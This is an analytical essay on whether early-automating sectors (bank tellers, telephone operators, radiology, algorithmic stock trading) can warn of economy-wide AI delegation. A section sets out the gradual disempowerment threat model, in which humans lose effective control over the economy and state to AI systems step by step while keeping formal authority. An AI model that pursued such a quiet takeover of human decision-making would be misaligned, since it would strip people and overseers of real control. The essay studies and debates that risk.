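# Early-automating sectors as sentinels for economy-wide AI delegation

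## What a sentinel sector is and what it is meant to warn of

A sentinel sector is a part of the economy that people watch because they expect changes there to precede similar changes elsewhere. The term comes from disease monitoring, and in debates about artificial intelligence the change being watched for is the delegation of work and decisions to machines. Bank counter service, stock trading, translation, content moderation, customer service and software development all delegated some of their work to machines before most other sectors did, and people have drawn lessons from each for the rest of the economy.

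The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, regards professional stock trading without computer algorithms as the exception by now, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's summary of the regulator's guidance. This may help predict how hospitals will decide whom to admit, how courts will decide on bail, or how ministries will award contracts, if the pressures that changed trading now also affect hospitals and courts. But trading may be an unusual kind of work, and hospitals may develop differently. To find out, one has to specify what changed in trading and what one expects to change in hospitals, because people use "automation" to mean several different things.

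### Delegation, displacement and decision authority

A grocery shop's manager might walk the aisles every evening and write out the next day's order. The owner then installs software that drafts the order from the till records.

Delegation here means letting an AI or other automated system do a task or make a decision that a person handled before. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the word more strictly, to mean handing over authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. The looser meaning suits a comparison of sectors better because it applies whether or not authority was handed over too.

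Displacement is the loss of paid human work to automation, measured in jobs, hours or pay. If software takes over one of a shop manager's tasks and the owner then cuts the manager's evening hours, the software has displaced some paid work. If the manager spends the freed hour serving customers instead, the shop has delegated the task without displacing any paid work.

Decision authority is the effective power to settle an outcome, including the power to set the rules, override the system or stop it. In the shop, it belongs to whoever can change how much stock the software aims to hold, remove a line from the order, or switch the software off. On paper that is still the manager, but it may not be in practice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modeled this gap by separating formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control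 over decisions. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each put effort into learning what possible projects are worth. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the boss is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves what he proposes, provided their interests overlap at least somewhat, because choosing blindly would probably turn out worse. The subordinate therefore determines the outcome with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, even though the boss could always have overruled him.

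Suppose the grocery order has 400 lines and the manager has time to think about 20 of them, so that *E* is 0.05. If the software has a usable proposal for 95% of the lines, it settles 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the order. The manager's contract still lets her strike out any line. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority downwards, and a manager with 400 lines and a delivery deadline faces both. Unlike the subordinate in their model, software has no career to advance, but its target can still differ from the shop's. A program built to avoid empty shelves will over-order, leaving the shop to pay for the waste.

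The last term, automated share, means the part of a sector's activity done without a person, and it depends on what is counted. The software may place 90% of the order lines but account for only half of the spending if the manager still orders the expensive Christmas stock herself. The same gap appears in financial markets, where an older ESMA study, described in WatersTechnology's *Esma Examines HFT, CSDs in Risk Report*, put high-frequency trading at around 60% of orders but 22% of value traded.

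"Without a person" is also ambiguous. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* explains that EU law calls trading algorithmic when a computer determines individual features of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. According to CMS, ESMA holds that trading can still count as algorithmic when a person intervenes before the order is sent. By that standard, the grocery order would count as algorithmic even on evenings when the manager reads it through.

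A high share also doesn't mean that anyone has lost control. The blog post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that programmers who all use AI to write all of their code aren't necessarily disempowered in any important sense. The grocery manager may well have gained power if she can now set one target and have 400 lines follow from it. Rubber-stamping the orders would suggest that she had lost control, and the post proposes detecting this by sending human overseers examples they ought to flag and seeing whether they do. In the shop, someone could add 3,000 pineapples to the draft order and check whether the manager flags them.

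### The gradual disempowerment argument

Lost jobs are one reason to want an early warning. The more far-reaching reason is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces their participation. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper given at the International Conference on Machine Learning, sets out the argument. *Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, restates it as a series of claims.

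The argument starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people tolerably well. This is partly because people control them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. A government that depends on its citizens' work has a reason to look after them whether or not they vote wisely, and a firm that depends on its staff has a reason to keep them.

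AI can take over more of the labour and the thinking without anyone being forced to hand it over. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a financial firm whose AI trading systems outcompete human traders. The firm succeeds, and its competitors copy it.

As people become less needed, they lose the influence that came with being needed. In the economy, they lose wages and a part in decisions. In the state, officials have less reason to put citizens' interests first once their labour is no longer worth much. In culture, media companies can use AI to make ever more addictive content that reshapes what people want. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may worsen these systems' existing faults by optimising for the wrong thing more powerfully than people could.

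Finally, the losses reinforce one another. Economic power shapes cultural narratives and political decisions, and cultural shifts change how people spend and vote. Kulveit and colleagues see this process ending in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which they class as an existential catastrophe. 80,000 Hours describes itself as very uncertain about how likely any of this is.

The early adopters in the trading-firm example don't feel disempowered, which makes early sectors harder to use as a warning. A sector well along this path could have rising profits and contented managers, so an observer looking for distress would find none.

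Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, raises a serious objection to the whole argument. If AI systems are aligned, meaning that they pursue what their owners want, it is unclear who loses control. Wages disappear, but the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems somehow earned wages of their own, governments could tax them. The people running the leading states and AI companies would keep their positions, and they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose them. Davidson expects these dynamics to leave a small number of people holding a great deal of power, which would be bad but would not mean that humanity had lost control. He guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses out even though alignment is solved are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

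The reply is that the objection wrongly assumes that holding an office or owning shares settles who decides. British tax officials still collect revenue in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how much they collect or how it is spent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows that people could similarly keep formal authority after losing effective influence. 80,000 Hours suggests how this might happen to a company. The board tries to change direction against its AI's advice, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. After that, the directors probably won't overrule the AI again, although they still have the authority to do so.

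This reply seems right that formal control is poor evidence of real control. It is weaker on Davidson's question of how the few dozen people at the very top would lose their control. The royal example doesn't help much with that question, since English kings lost their powers through civil war and overthrow, and everybody noticed. But the dispute matters less for early warning than it may appear to, because patients, defendants and junior officials could lose influence on either account.

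Davidson also asks why people can't just respond to these problems as they emerge, since a gradual process leaves time to study it. This is close to an argument for sentinels, because people can respond this way only if the problems emerge somewhere early and in a form they recognise. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, doubts there will be a clear moment when humans lose control. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026), he describes thousands or millions of individually sensible delegations adding up to a situation in which no human is really deciding anything.

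### What a sentinel claim asserts

Calling sector A a sentinel for sector B means claiming that A changed first, that B will follow after some lag, and that the same cause operates in both. Any one of these claims can be false even when the other two appear true.

In the strictest version, sector B retraces sector A's path *L* years later, so that *s*(B, *t*) = *s*(A, *t* − *L*). Here *s*(A, *t*) is the automated share of sector A in year *t*, and *L* is the lead time, the interval between a signal in the sentinel and the same change in the wider population. Probably nobody believes this exactly, but the equation is useful because it requires two things that looser versions leave out, the same measure in both sectors and a number for *L*. No year's evidence can refute a prediction that hospitals will follow the stock market "eventually", because it gives no value for *L*.

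The common cause is the hardest part to establish, and a similar task in both sectors is only weak evidence of it. Suppose sector A is the grocery shop and sector B is a hospital pharmacy that orders drugs. The ordering software spread among shops because it cost less than the manager's time and because a bad order meant only a crate of spoiled milk. The first reason also applies to the pharmacy, but the second doesn't, because a bad order there may leave a patient without medicine.

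A better comparison would look at properties of the task. Tomašev and colleagues list several that affect how safely one can delegate it, including verifiability (how easily someone can check the result) and reversibility (how far someone can undo the effects). But these properties alone don't predict adoption. Tomašev and colleagues count executing a financial trade among irreversible tasks, which call for stricter limits, yet trading was automated early. Anyone ranking sectors by reversibility alone would have wrongly placed it late.

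Another difficulty is that people in sector B can see what is happening in sector A. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for containing only feedback that strengthens the trend. He argues that people interpret what a technology is doing to them and organise in response. His examples are nineteenth-century machine-breaking, which had mostly short-lived effects, and recent collective bargaining and strikes in creative industries over rules to limit AI. If he is right, news from A can stop B from following. An observer would then record the warning as a false alarm, even though it had led people to prevent what it warned of.

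### Order, pace and form

A sentinel sector might preview at least three things: the order in which sectors change, how fast they change, and the form the loss of control takes. Even a sound sentinel may be informative about only some of these.

Working out the order in which sectors automate requires only dates, and a ministry could use that order to judge whether it will be automated before or after the courts. Pace is harder to infer. One could measure it as the number of years a sector takes to go from 10% to 90% automated, but that number depends on local costs, laws and resistance as well as on the technology. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China because their institutions differ, so a sector's pace in one country may be a poor guide to the same sector's pace in another.

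Form is about who ends up holding which powers, and it is the most important thing to know when assessing the gradual disempowerment argument. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) offers a way to describe form using an idea from social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. The idea is a decisive coalition, a set of participants who can settle a question if they agree. In their account, human agency can erode in three ways.

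- Human disenfranchisement removes people from the deciding group. The grocery order now goes out without the manager seeing it.
- AI enfranchisement adds AI systems to the group. Any large order now needs the software's approval as well as the manager's.
- AI agenda control leaves the group alone and changes what reaches it. The manager picks freely among three suppliers, and the software has already dropped the fourth.

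Moon and Boudreaux propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the smallest ones are, and who belongs to them. The extreme case is a single smallest coalition that decides everything. They also note that no widely accepted metrics for this erosion exist, so past cases will seldom include such figures. The automated share is often reported. It would change when the manager is removed from the order but not when the supplier vanishes, because in that case a person still makes every choice.

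In RAND's interview, Boudreaux suggests some simpler signs: how often people override the AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether the system handles one task or many. He emphasizes trends over time, which is sensible because a single reading can be hard to interpret. A manager who overrides 1% of recommendations may have excellent software or may have stopped checking them.

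Official titles can mislead in the opposite direction. One of Kulveit's co-authors recounts in the *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* that Albania has appointed an AI system called Diella as a government minister. The Albanian government built Diella with Microsoft, using OpenAI's models, and it was already a chatbot helping citizens with online services. A count of formal posts would include Diella as an AI running a ministry, even though the title doesn't show whether any official lost influence over decisions.

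We have to ask three questions about every early-automating sector: how far delegation went and on what measure, what people inferred from it about other work, and what happened in that other work. Answering the second question requires predictions made beforehand, preferably naming a sector and a date, because almost any outcome can be made to look foreseen in hindsight. Answering the third requires using the same measure as the first. If the predicted lag has not yet passed, the answer is not yet known.

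## Bank tellers, telephone operators and radiologists: early signals that misled

The bank teller may be the most cited example in arguments about automation and jobs, and people have used it to support opposite conclusions. In June 2011 President Obama gave the cash machine as an example of businesses getting by with fewer workers. *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), a post on the Conversable Economist blog, contrasted his remark with data showing that US teller numbers had held steady or risen slightly as the machines spread. After that, people mostly used the example as reassurance. In August 2026 the chief economist of the investment firm Vanguard was still using it, describing AI and jobs as being in an "ATM phase" (Schickling, 2026, *Vanguard Chief Economist*), although banks had by then been cutting teller jobs for well over a decade.

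### Cash machines and the branch boom

The first US cash machine opened on Long Island in 1969. The country had about 100,000 of them by 1990 and 400,000 by 2015. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) reports that teller employment rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, which was a smaller share of the workforce.

*Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) gives the usual explanation. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers needed to run an average urban branch from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers increased the number of urban branches by 43%. Tellers also spent less time counting notes and more time selling financial services, which made each of them more valuable to the bank.

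The same logic applies to any job. If a machine removes a share *s* of the labour in each unit of output, employment stays level only if output grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Bessen's other example is the power loom, which removed 98% of the labour in a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century. Output therefore had to grow fifty-fold to keep the same number of weavers at work, and since factory weaving jobs increased, it must have grown by more than that. (Factory jobs leave out the handloom weavers who had worked at home.)

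As *s* approaches 1, the required growth increases without limit. This is why Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, separates partial automation from complete automation, which he thinks is rare. He traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared largely because of automation.

### What the branch figures count

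Bessen's own figures for tellers fail this test. A drop from 20 tellers per branch to 13 makes *s* 35%, so banks needed 54% more branches to keep teller numbers level. Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox* reports his starting figure as about 21, which raises the requirement to 62%. With only 43% more branches, teller numbers should have fallen by 7% or 11%, depending on the starting figure.

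The most likely explanation is that the 20 and the 13 count all branch employees, not just tellers. *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches* (Hannan and Hanweck, 2008), a Federal Reserve working paper, reports that the average urban branch of a commercial bank had about 20 employees in 1988, 16 by 1994 and a little over 13 by 2004. It also reports the 43%, but for a period ending in 2006.

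Other evidence from the period fits this reading. Radecki (1997), in *Potential Employment Effects of the Restructuring of Retail Banking*, put the total staff of a conventional branch at the equivalent of twelve full-time employees. Osterberg and Sterk (1997), in *Do More Banking Offices Mean More Banking Services?*, counted 71,137 bank offices in mid-1996, plus 10,241 offices of thrifts (savings institutions). Thirteen tellers per office would make more than a million tellers, but there were about half a million, or about six per office.

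The branch boom also looks smaller when savings associations are included. The 43% covers only commercial banks, which were replacing savings associations, partly by buying them. Hannan and Hanweck counted both and found that urban branches grew by only 13%. The US population grew by 21% between 1988 and 2005, so there were fewer branches per person by the end. If teller numbers stayed level while branches grew by 13%, tellers per branch fell by little more than a tenth, not by a third.

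All this weakens the claim that cash machines saved tellers' jobs by making branches cheap. Hannan and Hanweck estimate that a 10% increase in an urban market's population raises the number of branches by about 7%, so population growth alone would account for a rise of roughly 14%. Lifting state limits on branching added about another 10%. Together these effects exceed the actual increase in branches. Hannan and Hanweck did find that branches shrank most in size where their number grew most, as Bessen's mechanism would produce, but they decline to infer a cause. Lower costs may have kept open some branches that banks would otherwise have closed, but the published figures can't show how many.

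Teller numbers alone would not have shown the drop in overall bank employment. Craig (1997), in *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?*, reported that employment in banking had fallen considerably over the previous decade while the industry grew. Morisi (1996), in *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology*, thought that cash machines may have contributed, along with bank failures and mergers. Another Federal Reserve article, *The long-run demand for labor in the banking industry* (1997), found that technology explained the drop only at large banks and that acquisitions explained very little of it.

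### The fall after 2007

The number of bank tellers in the US had begun to fall by 2011, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual survey of employers. *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* lists 607,960 tellers, and the May 2011 edition lists 544,150. The bureau counted 442,120 in May 2019 and 340,820 in May 2023, 44% fewer than in 2007.

In a March 2026 essay, the writer David Oks blames the smartphone for the decline in teller jobs. He argues that cash machines took over one task inside the branch, whereas mobile banking gave customers a reason not to visit at all. The Bureau of Labor Statistics partly agrees. In *Tellers*, updated in August 2026, it attributes the decline in branches to technological change such as depositing cheques by phone, and projects that teller jobs will fall from 339,200 in 2025 to 294,500 by 2035.

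The timing of the decline only partly fits the idea that smartphones caused it. Banks cut about 16,000 teller jobs a year between 2007 and 2011, when few people banked by phone. The financial crisis is a more plausible cause for those years. Losses then slowed to about 13,000 a year from 2011 to 2019 and rose to about 25,000 a year from 2019 to 2023. The pandemic may well have caused that rise by closing lobbies and pushing customers online, but it can't explain the whole decline, because 62% of the job losses since 2007 came before it.

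Mergers are harder to rule out. Hannan and Hanweck cite earlier research in which mergers led to fewer offices per person only where both banks had branches in the same zip code. Such mergers probably caused some of the closures after 2010, though how many is unclear. Some of the fall in teller numbers may also come from changes of job title, which lower the count of tellers without reducing staff. An official of the American Bankers Association told Bankrate that the teller was turning into a "universal banker", who works both at the counter and at the desks where customers have longer conversations.

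Estimates of the number of tellers also vary by source. Oks counts 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010, while the March 2012 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* gives 560,000 for the same year, 27% of them part-time. Excluding part-timers leaves about 409,000, which explains about two thirds of the gap. Data USA's *Tellers* also gives low figures, with 397,607 in 2014 and 248,195 in 2024. The rest of the gap probably arises because some counts come from employers and others from household surveys, in which people who do a teller's work under another title may not describe themselves as tellers.

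The number of tellers fell by a little over a third in both kinds of count, between 2011 and 2023 in the employers' count and between 2014 and 2024 in Data USA's. The two kinds of count can still give different dates for the start of a decline. In May 2016 Bessen reported, using census data, that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers had grown by 2% a year since 2000, but in the employers' count the number had been falling since some point between 2007 and 2011.

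### Replacing a task and replacing the branch

Oks concludes from the two halves of the story that automating tasks within an existing way of working leaves jobs largely intact, while replacing the whole way of working removes them. In terms of the formula, a cash machine raises *s* while customers keep coming, so growth can make up for the labour saved. A banking app shrinks the demand for branches, and then no value of *s* leaves tellers better off. Similarly, Bessen's 2016 paper lists telegraph operators among the occupations that declined because demand for their services disappeared, which he doesn't count as automation.

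But the first half of Oks's lesson is false as a general rule. Autor notes that the share of American workers employed in agriculture fell from 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000, mostly because of automated machinery and other technologies. Machines took over one task after another without replacing the farm itself. Jobs disappeared because people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, so demand didn't grow enough to offset the labour saved. Cash machines may now be reducing teller jobs in a similar way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects newer models, which can issue debit cards and detect counterfeit notes, to reduce the number of tellers per branch, and there is no longer a boom in new branches to offset that.

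The second half holds up better, but we need a way to apply it before the jobs disappear. In 2026 it is easy to say that the cash machine replaced a task and the smartphone replaced a system, but in 1975 a machine that gave out money at midnight might have looked like a new system too. A more usable test would be whether customers still have to go to where the worker is. Mobile banking customers usually don't, whereas cash machine users often did, because many machines stood in or beside a branch and customers still went inside for anything complicated.

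### Telephone operators

Telephone operators connected each call by hand at a switchboard. Machines did eventually take over this central task completely, but only after a long delay. Almon Strowger patented an automatic switch in 1891. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, began converting only in the late 1910s and took until the 1970s to finish.

*Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (2021), by the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, examines why AT&T took so long to automate its operators' work. Operators once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce, and the company had built the rest of its business around them. AT&T therefore had to adapt the switches and the company to each other. Customers, for example, needed telephones with dials and numbers that a machine could use.

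Even then, the switches paid for themselves only in larger markets, partly because the number of possible connections grows with roughly the square of the number of subscribers. A town with 1,000 telephones had about half a million possible connections, while a city with 100,000 had about five billion, and the city's operators had to pass many calls between exchanges. AT&T therefore converted big cities first and smaller places as costs fell.

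AT&T mechanised more than half of the network between 1920 and 1940. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), Feigenbaum and Gross use this staggered conversion to measure what happened to the workers. With census records, they compare young women in cities that had switched to dialling with those in cities that hadn't yet. After a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80%. Telephone operating had provided about 2% of young women's jobs, and a larger share for teenagers.

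Later cohorts of young women were nevertheless about as likely to have jobs as before, because growth in clerical work and lower-paid service work made up for the lost operator jobs. But when Feigenbaum and Gross followed women who were already operators through linked census records, they found that ten years later these women were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or to have left the labour force.

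This is better evidence than anything in the teller debate because it has a comparison group. But it concerns the loss of one occupation while office work was expanding, so we can infer little from it about what would happen if clerical and service jobs were automated at the same time. It also shows how an average can hide harm, since the employment rate of young women would have given no warning that experienced operators were losing their livelihoods. The last operator jobs took a long time to disappear. In December 2001, the Bureau of Labor Statistics still expected 41,000 switchboard oper



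jobs, including those at answering services, to disappear by 2010 (*Employment decline in selected occupations, projected 2000-10*).

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. He had grounds for this, since even Bessen, who argued that computers would not cause mass unemployment, had written a year earlier that computers could diagnose breast cancer from X-rays at least as well as the average radiologist.

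American hospitals kept training radiologists despite Hinton's advice to stop. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that US programmes had offered a record 1,208 training positions in diagnostic radiology that year, 4% more than in 2024. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, and vacancy rates were at record levels. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

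Mousa counted more than 700 radiology models that US regulators had cleared, and the Mayo Clinic was using many of them. But most of these tools looked for one kind of finding in one kind of scan, and a radiologist still had to read the whole image and sign the report. Radiologists also spent only 36% of their time reading images in a study of three hospitals that Mousa cites, and much of the rest working with patients and colleagues or supervising scans. If software took over all the reading, the number of scans would have to grow by 56% to keep employment level. That is a large increase, but faster and cheaper readings would lead doctors to order more scans.

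Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. The hiring figures can't show whether he was right about the direction, because humans still read almost every scan during that period. A system that could read and report on any scan by itself would be more like the banking app than the cash machine. But the timing mattered for deciding whom to train, because an American radiologist needs about nine years of training after college. If medical schools had taken his advice in 2016, hospitals would have been short of new radiologists in 2025, when they already couldn't fill their vacancies.

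### How the forecasts went wrong

Some forecasters correctly identified the technology that would reduce teller jobs but misjudged when it would do so. Radecki warned in 1997 that branch employment could fall by half as banks moved to telephone service and small supermarket branches, with electronic banking making remote service even cheaper. Teller numbers rose for about another ten years and then fell by 44%. In 2001 the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 59,000 fewer tellers by 2010, but the number rose. In 2012 it projected 1% growth by 2020, but the 2019 count was about a fifth below the starting figure. Its forecasters knew about online and mobile banking, which the 2012 edition mentions, but expected the remaining growth in branches to roughly offset the effect. For a sentinel, a correct account of the mechanism may therefore give almost no information about the lead time.

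Others identified the trend correctly but misjudged its cause. When Obama spoke in 2011, banks were cutting tellers, but cash machines had been spreading for four decades and were unlikely to explain a decline that had only just begun. The optimists made a similar mistake if they credited cash machines with a rise in branches that owed more to population growth, deregulation and the decline of savings associations. Such mistakes matter more when someone applies the lesson to another sector. Someone who believes tellers kept their jobs because branches became cheaper to run will expect cheaper legal research to bring more law offices, but there is no reason to expect this if deregulation was the cause.

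Hinton mistook a task for the whole job. So did Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, whose 2013 study put 47% of US employment at high risk from computers. They and a group of machine-learning researchers had judged 37 occupations fully automatable with the technology of the time, including accountants, loan officers and couriers. Bessen found in 2016 that none of the 37 had been completely automated. It is just as easy to wrongly assume that a job is safe because some of its tasks are. In 2015 tellers still advised customers and sold loans, which no cash machine could do, but banks cut teller jobs as fewer customers came in.

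## Stock trading: how algorithms came to place most orders

In stock trading, machines took over nearly every step between an investor's decision and the finished trade, mostly between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, while people largely kept making the decisions. Cash machines, by contrast, took over only one of the bank teller's tasks.

### From decision to execution

Suppose a manager at a pension fund decides to buy 50,000 shares in a carmaker. Buying them all at once would push up the price, so the fund has to spread the purchase out.

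*Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) describes the stages of an investment firm's share purchase. The firm's order management system combines a fund manager's order with orders for the same share from the firm's other funds and checks that the combined order complies with the rules. A second system divides this order among brokers and their algorithms. The chosen algorithm then splits this "parent" order into many small "child" orders and decides the timing, price and size of each. A router sends each child order to a trading venue, where a computer matches it with a sell order, often from a high-frequency trading firm.

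Beason and Wahal's data come from one large provider of these algorithms. Between 2012 and 2016, its clients submitted 2.3 million parent orders, from which its algorithms generated 300 million child orders, or about 130 per parent order. Even if people wrote every parent order, they wrote fewer than 1% of all orders, although they decided what to buy and how much. The clients wanted to trade $675 billion of shares, but the child orders added up to $2.1 trillion, presumably because the algorithms cancelled many of them and placed new ones.

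Machines took over these stages out of order. Matching came early. Venues that match orders by fixed rules date from the late 1960s and became popular in the mid-1990s, according to the US Congressional Research Service's 2014 report *High-Frequency Trading*. Order placement followed in the 2000s. Skinner's *More Banking Statistics* puts algorithmic traders at 40% of orders on the London Stock Exchange in 2006 and 60% in 2007. Machines also took over market making, the business of standing ready to buy and sell, in that decade. High-frequency traders accounted for less than 10% of US share trades at the start of the decade, according to The Brattle Group's *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2011).

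The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), where brokers and market makers still met in person, automated later than its rivals. Between October 2006 and January 2007 it introduced a "Hybrid" system that executed more orders automatically, and the floor's share of NYSE trading volume dropped from 15% to 11%.

### The rules that opened the way

Three changes by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) helped high-frequency trading grow, according to the Congressional Research Service. One was Regulation ATS, adopted in 1998, which made it easier to set up alternative trading systems, venues that brokers run in competition with the exchanges.

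Decimal prices followed in 2000. Until then, US exchanges had quoted prices in fractions of a dollar, such as sixteenths. A market maker who bought at one price and sold a sixteenth higher earned 6.25 cents a share. Once prices moved in cents, a competitor could accept a margin of one cent. A market maker who matched that margin had to trade about six times as many shares for the same income, which was much easier for a computer than for a person.

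The last change, Regulation NMS in 2005, required venues to send an order on to whichever venue showed the best price, and to improve the links between them. By 2014 US shares traded on 13 exchanges and about 40 dark pools, which are private venues that don't display their orders. No person could compare prices across so many venues quickly enough, and fast firms made money from tiny price differences between venues.

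The SEC wanted more competition and better prices for investors. None of these rules required anyone to automate, but automation was the cheapest way to compete under them. Trading is a weaker sentinel as a result, because hospitals and courts have no equivalent of Regulation NMS.

### How large is the automated share?

Most published figures are for high-frequency trading (HFT), and they differ even for the same country and year. Aite Group's *New World Order* (2009) put HFT at more than 60% of average daily volume in US shares. Easthope and Lee (2009), in *Demystifying and Evaluating High Frequency Equities Trading*, estimated 42% for the last quarter of that year. The Congressional Research Service cites the broker Rosenblatt Securities, which put the share at up to two thirds between 2008 and 2011 and at about half soon after.

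People often repeat a figure of 73% for high-frequency trading's (HFT's) share of US equity trading, sometimes within a range of "60–73%". The 73% comes from a July 2009 commentary by the research firm TABB Group. Mondo Visione's *New TABB Group Research On US Equity High-Frequency Trading* (2009) records that TABB cut it to 70% that September, and press reports later gave TABB's figure for 2009 as 61%. By then, Skinner noticed, Wikipedia also had the 73% but credited it to Aite. The range seems to combine Aite's figure with the one TABB had abandoned, so both the range and the 73% are best discarded. Old numbers also persisted in the press. In WatersTechnology's *The Industry Needs to Come Together on Policing Itself*, a columnist describes reading on a Monday that HFT made up 51% of US trading and on the Tuesday that it made up 70%.

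Some of the disagreement could come from different ways of counting trades, since every trade has a buyer and a seller. If high-frequency traders do a share *h* of all the buying and selling, and traders meet at random, the share of trades with a high-frequency trader on at least one side is 1 − (1 − *h*)². If *h* is 42%, this is 66%. Easthope and Lee's estimate and Rosenblatt's could therefore both describe the same market, although the headline figures don't show how each firm counted.

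*High-frequency trading activity in the EU* (2014), by the EU regulator ESMA, applies two methods to the same trades and shows how much the choice of method matters. It covers 100 stocks from nine countries in May 2013.

| HFT's share of | Counting firms that specialise in HFT | Counting by how long orders last |
|---|---|---|
| Value traded | 24% | 43% |
| Number of trades | 30% | 49% |
| Number of orders | 58% | 76% |

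The first method counts everything that specialist HFT firms trade and leaves out investment banks that trade the same way. The second classifies firms separately for each stock, according to WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders*, so a bank can count as a high-frequency trader in one share and not in another. Of the second method's 43%, specialist firms account for 19 points, investment banks for 22 and other firms for 2. Compared with the first method, it adds 24 points from banks and other firms and excludes 5 points of specialist trading that was too slow to qualify.

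HFT is only one part of algorithmic trading. The pension fund's order for carmaker shares is algorithmic, but it isn't HFT, because the fund may hold the shares for years. The fall in HFT's share of US trading from two thirds to a half did not mean that people had taken the work back. HFT firms' profits were falling too, and the Congressional Research Service reports one explanation, which is that the rest of the market had caught up by adopting order-routing software and other tools. If so, automation was still spreading while HFT's share fell, and anyone tracking HFT alone could have mistaken the fall for a retreat from automation.

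ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) calls professional trading without algorithms an exception, but gives no percentage for algorithmic trading as a whole. Its definition includes even orders that a trader approves one by one, so nearly all trading could count as algorithmic while people still chose every investment.

The same definition excludes programs that only alert a trader to an opportunity, as long as the trader then places the order without an algorithm. Moon and Boudreaux would call this AI agenda control if the program determined which opportunities the trader saw. For example, a bank could let software pick the ten shares that its traders look at each morning, and this would not count as algorithmic trading if the traders typed in their own orders.

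### The closure of the New York trading floor

By 2020 the NYSE was the only one of the 13 US exchanges that still used floor traders. About 80% of its volume was electronic, according to *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020), also by the Congressional Research Service. But the floor's share looks larger when measured by order flow, about a third of which went through floor brokers, according to Markets Media.

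On 23 March 2020, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) closed its trading floor because of COVID-19 and became fully electronic. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) used the closure as a natural experiment, comparing the change in NYSE stocks with the change in similar stocks on Nasdaq, which had no trading floor. Subtracting one change from the other removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as the general panic of that month.

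The spread, which is the gap between buying and selling prices, rose by 11% as a proportion of the share price, according to Money (2023). *Not so fast, robots* (University at Buffalo School of Management, 2023) reports that pricing errors rose by 2–6%. These effects are modest. An 11% rise in a five-cent spread adds about half a cent a share, which matters mainly to institutions that trade in bulk.

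The effects were strongest around the opening and closing auctions, when the exchange collects orders and sets a single price for each stock, according to passages from the 2020 working paper quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*. Brogaard and colleagues argued in the paper that automation works least well where the work is least routine, and the auctions are the most complex part of the day.

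The pandemic may have affected NYSE companies differently from Nasdaq companies, even after matching. The two-step reopening helps address this concern. Brokers returned on 26 May while the market makers stayed remote. On 17 June some market makers came back and could run auctions by hand, although they could not yet accept spoken bids, according to Mondo Visione's *NYSE Trading Floor Opens To Designated Market Makers* (2020). Brogaard and colleagues infer from the differences between the two steps that people meeting in person pass on useful information that algorithms lack.

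Hu and Murphy (2020) studied the same closure in *Vestigial Tails?* and reached a less favorable conclusion about the floor. They looked at the closing auction, where floor brokers could add or change orders until ten seconds before the 4pm close, while other traders generally had to submit theirs by 3:50pm. As a result, the forecast of the closing price that everyone else saw left out much of the trading still to come.

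When the floor closed, this privilege disappeared and the forecasts improved. The share of the auction's final volume already matched five minutes before the close rose from 56% to 84%, and the gap between the forecast price and the final price shrank by about 31%. There was no significant change at Nasdaq, and the NYSE's improvements disappeared when the brokers returned.

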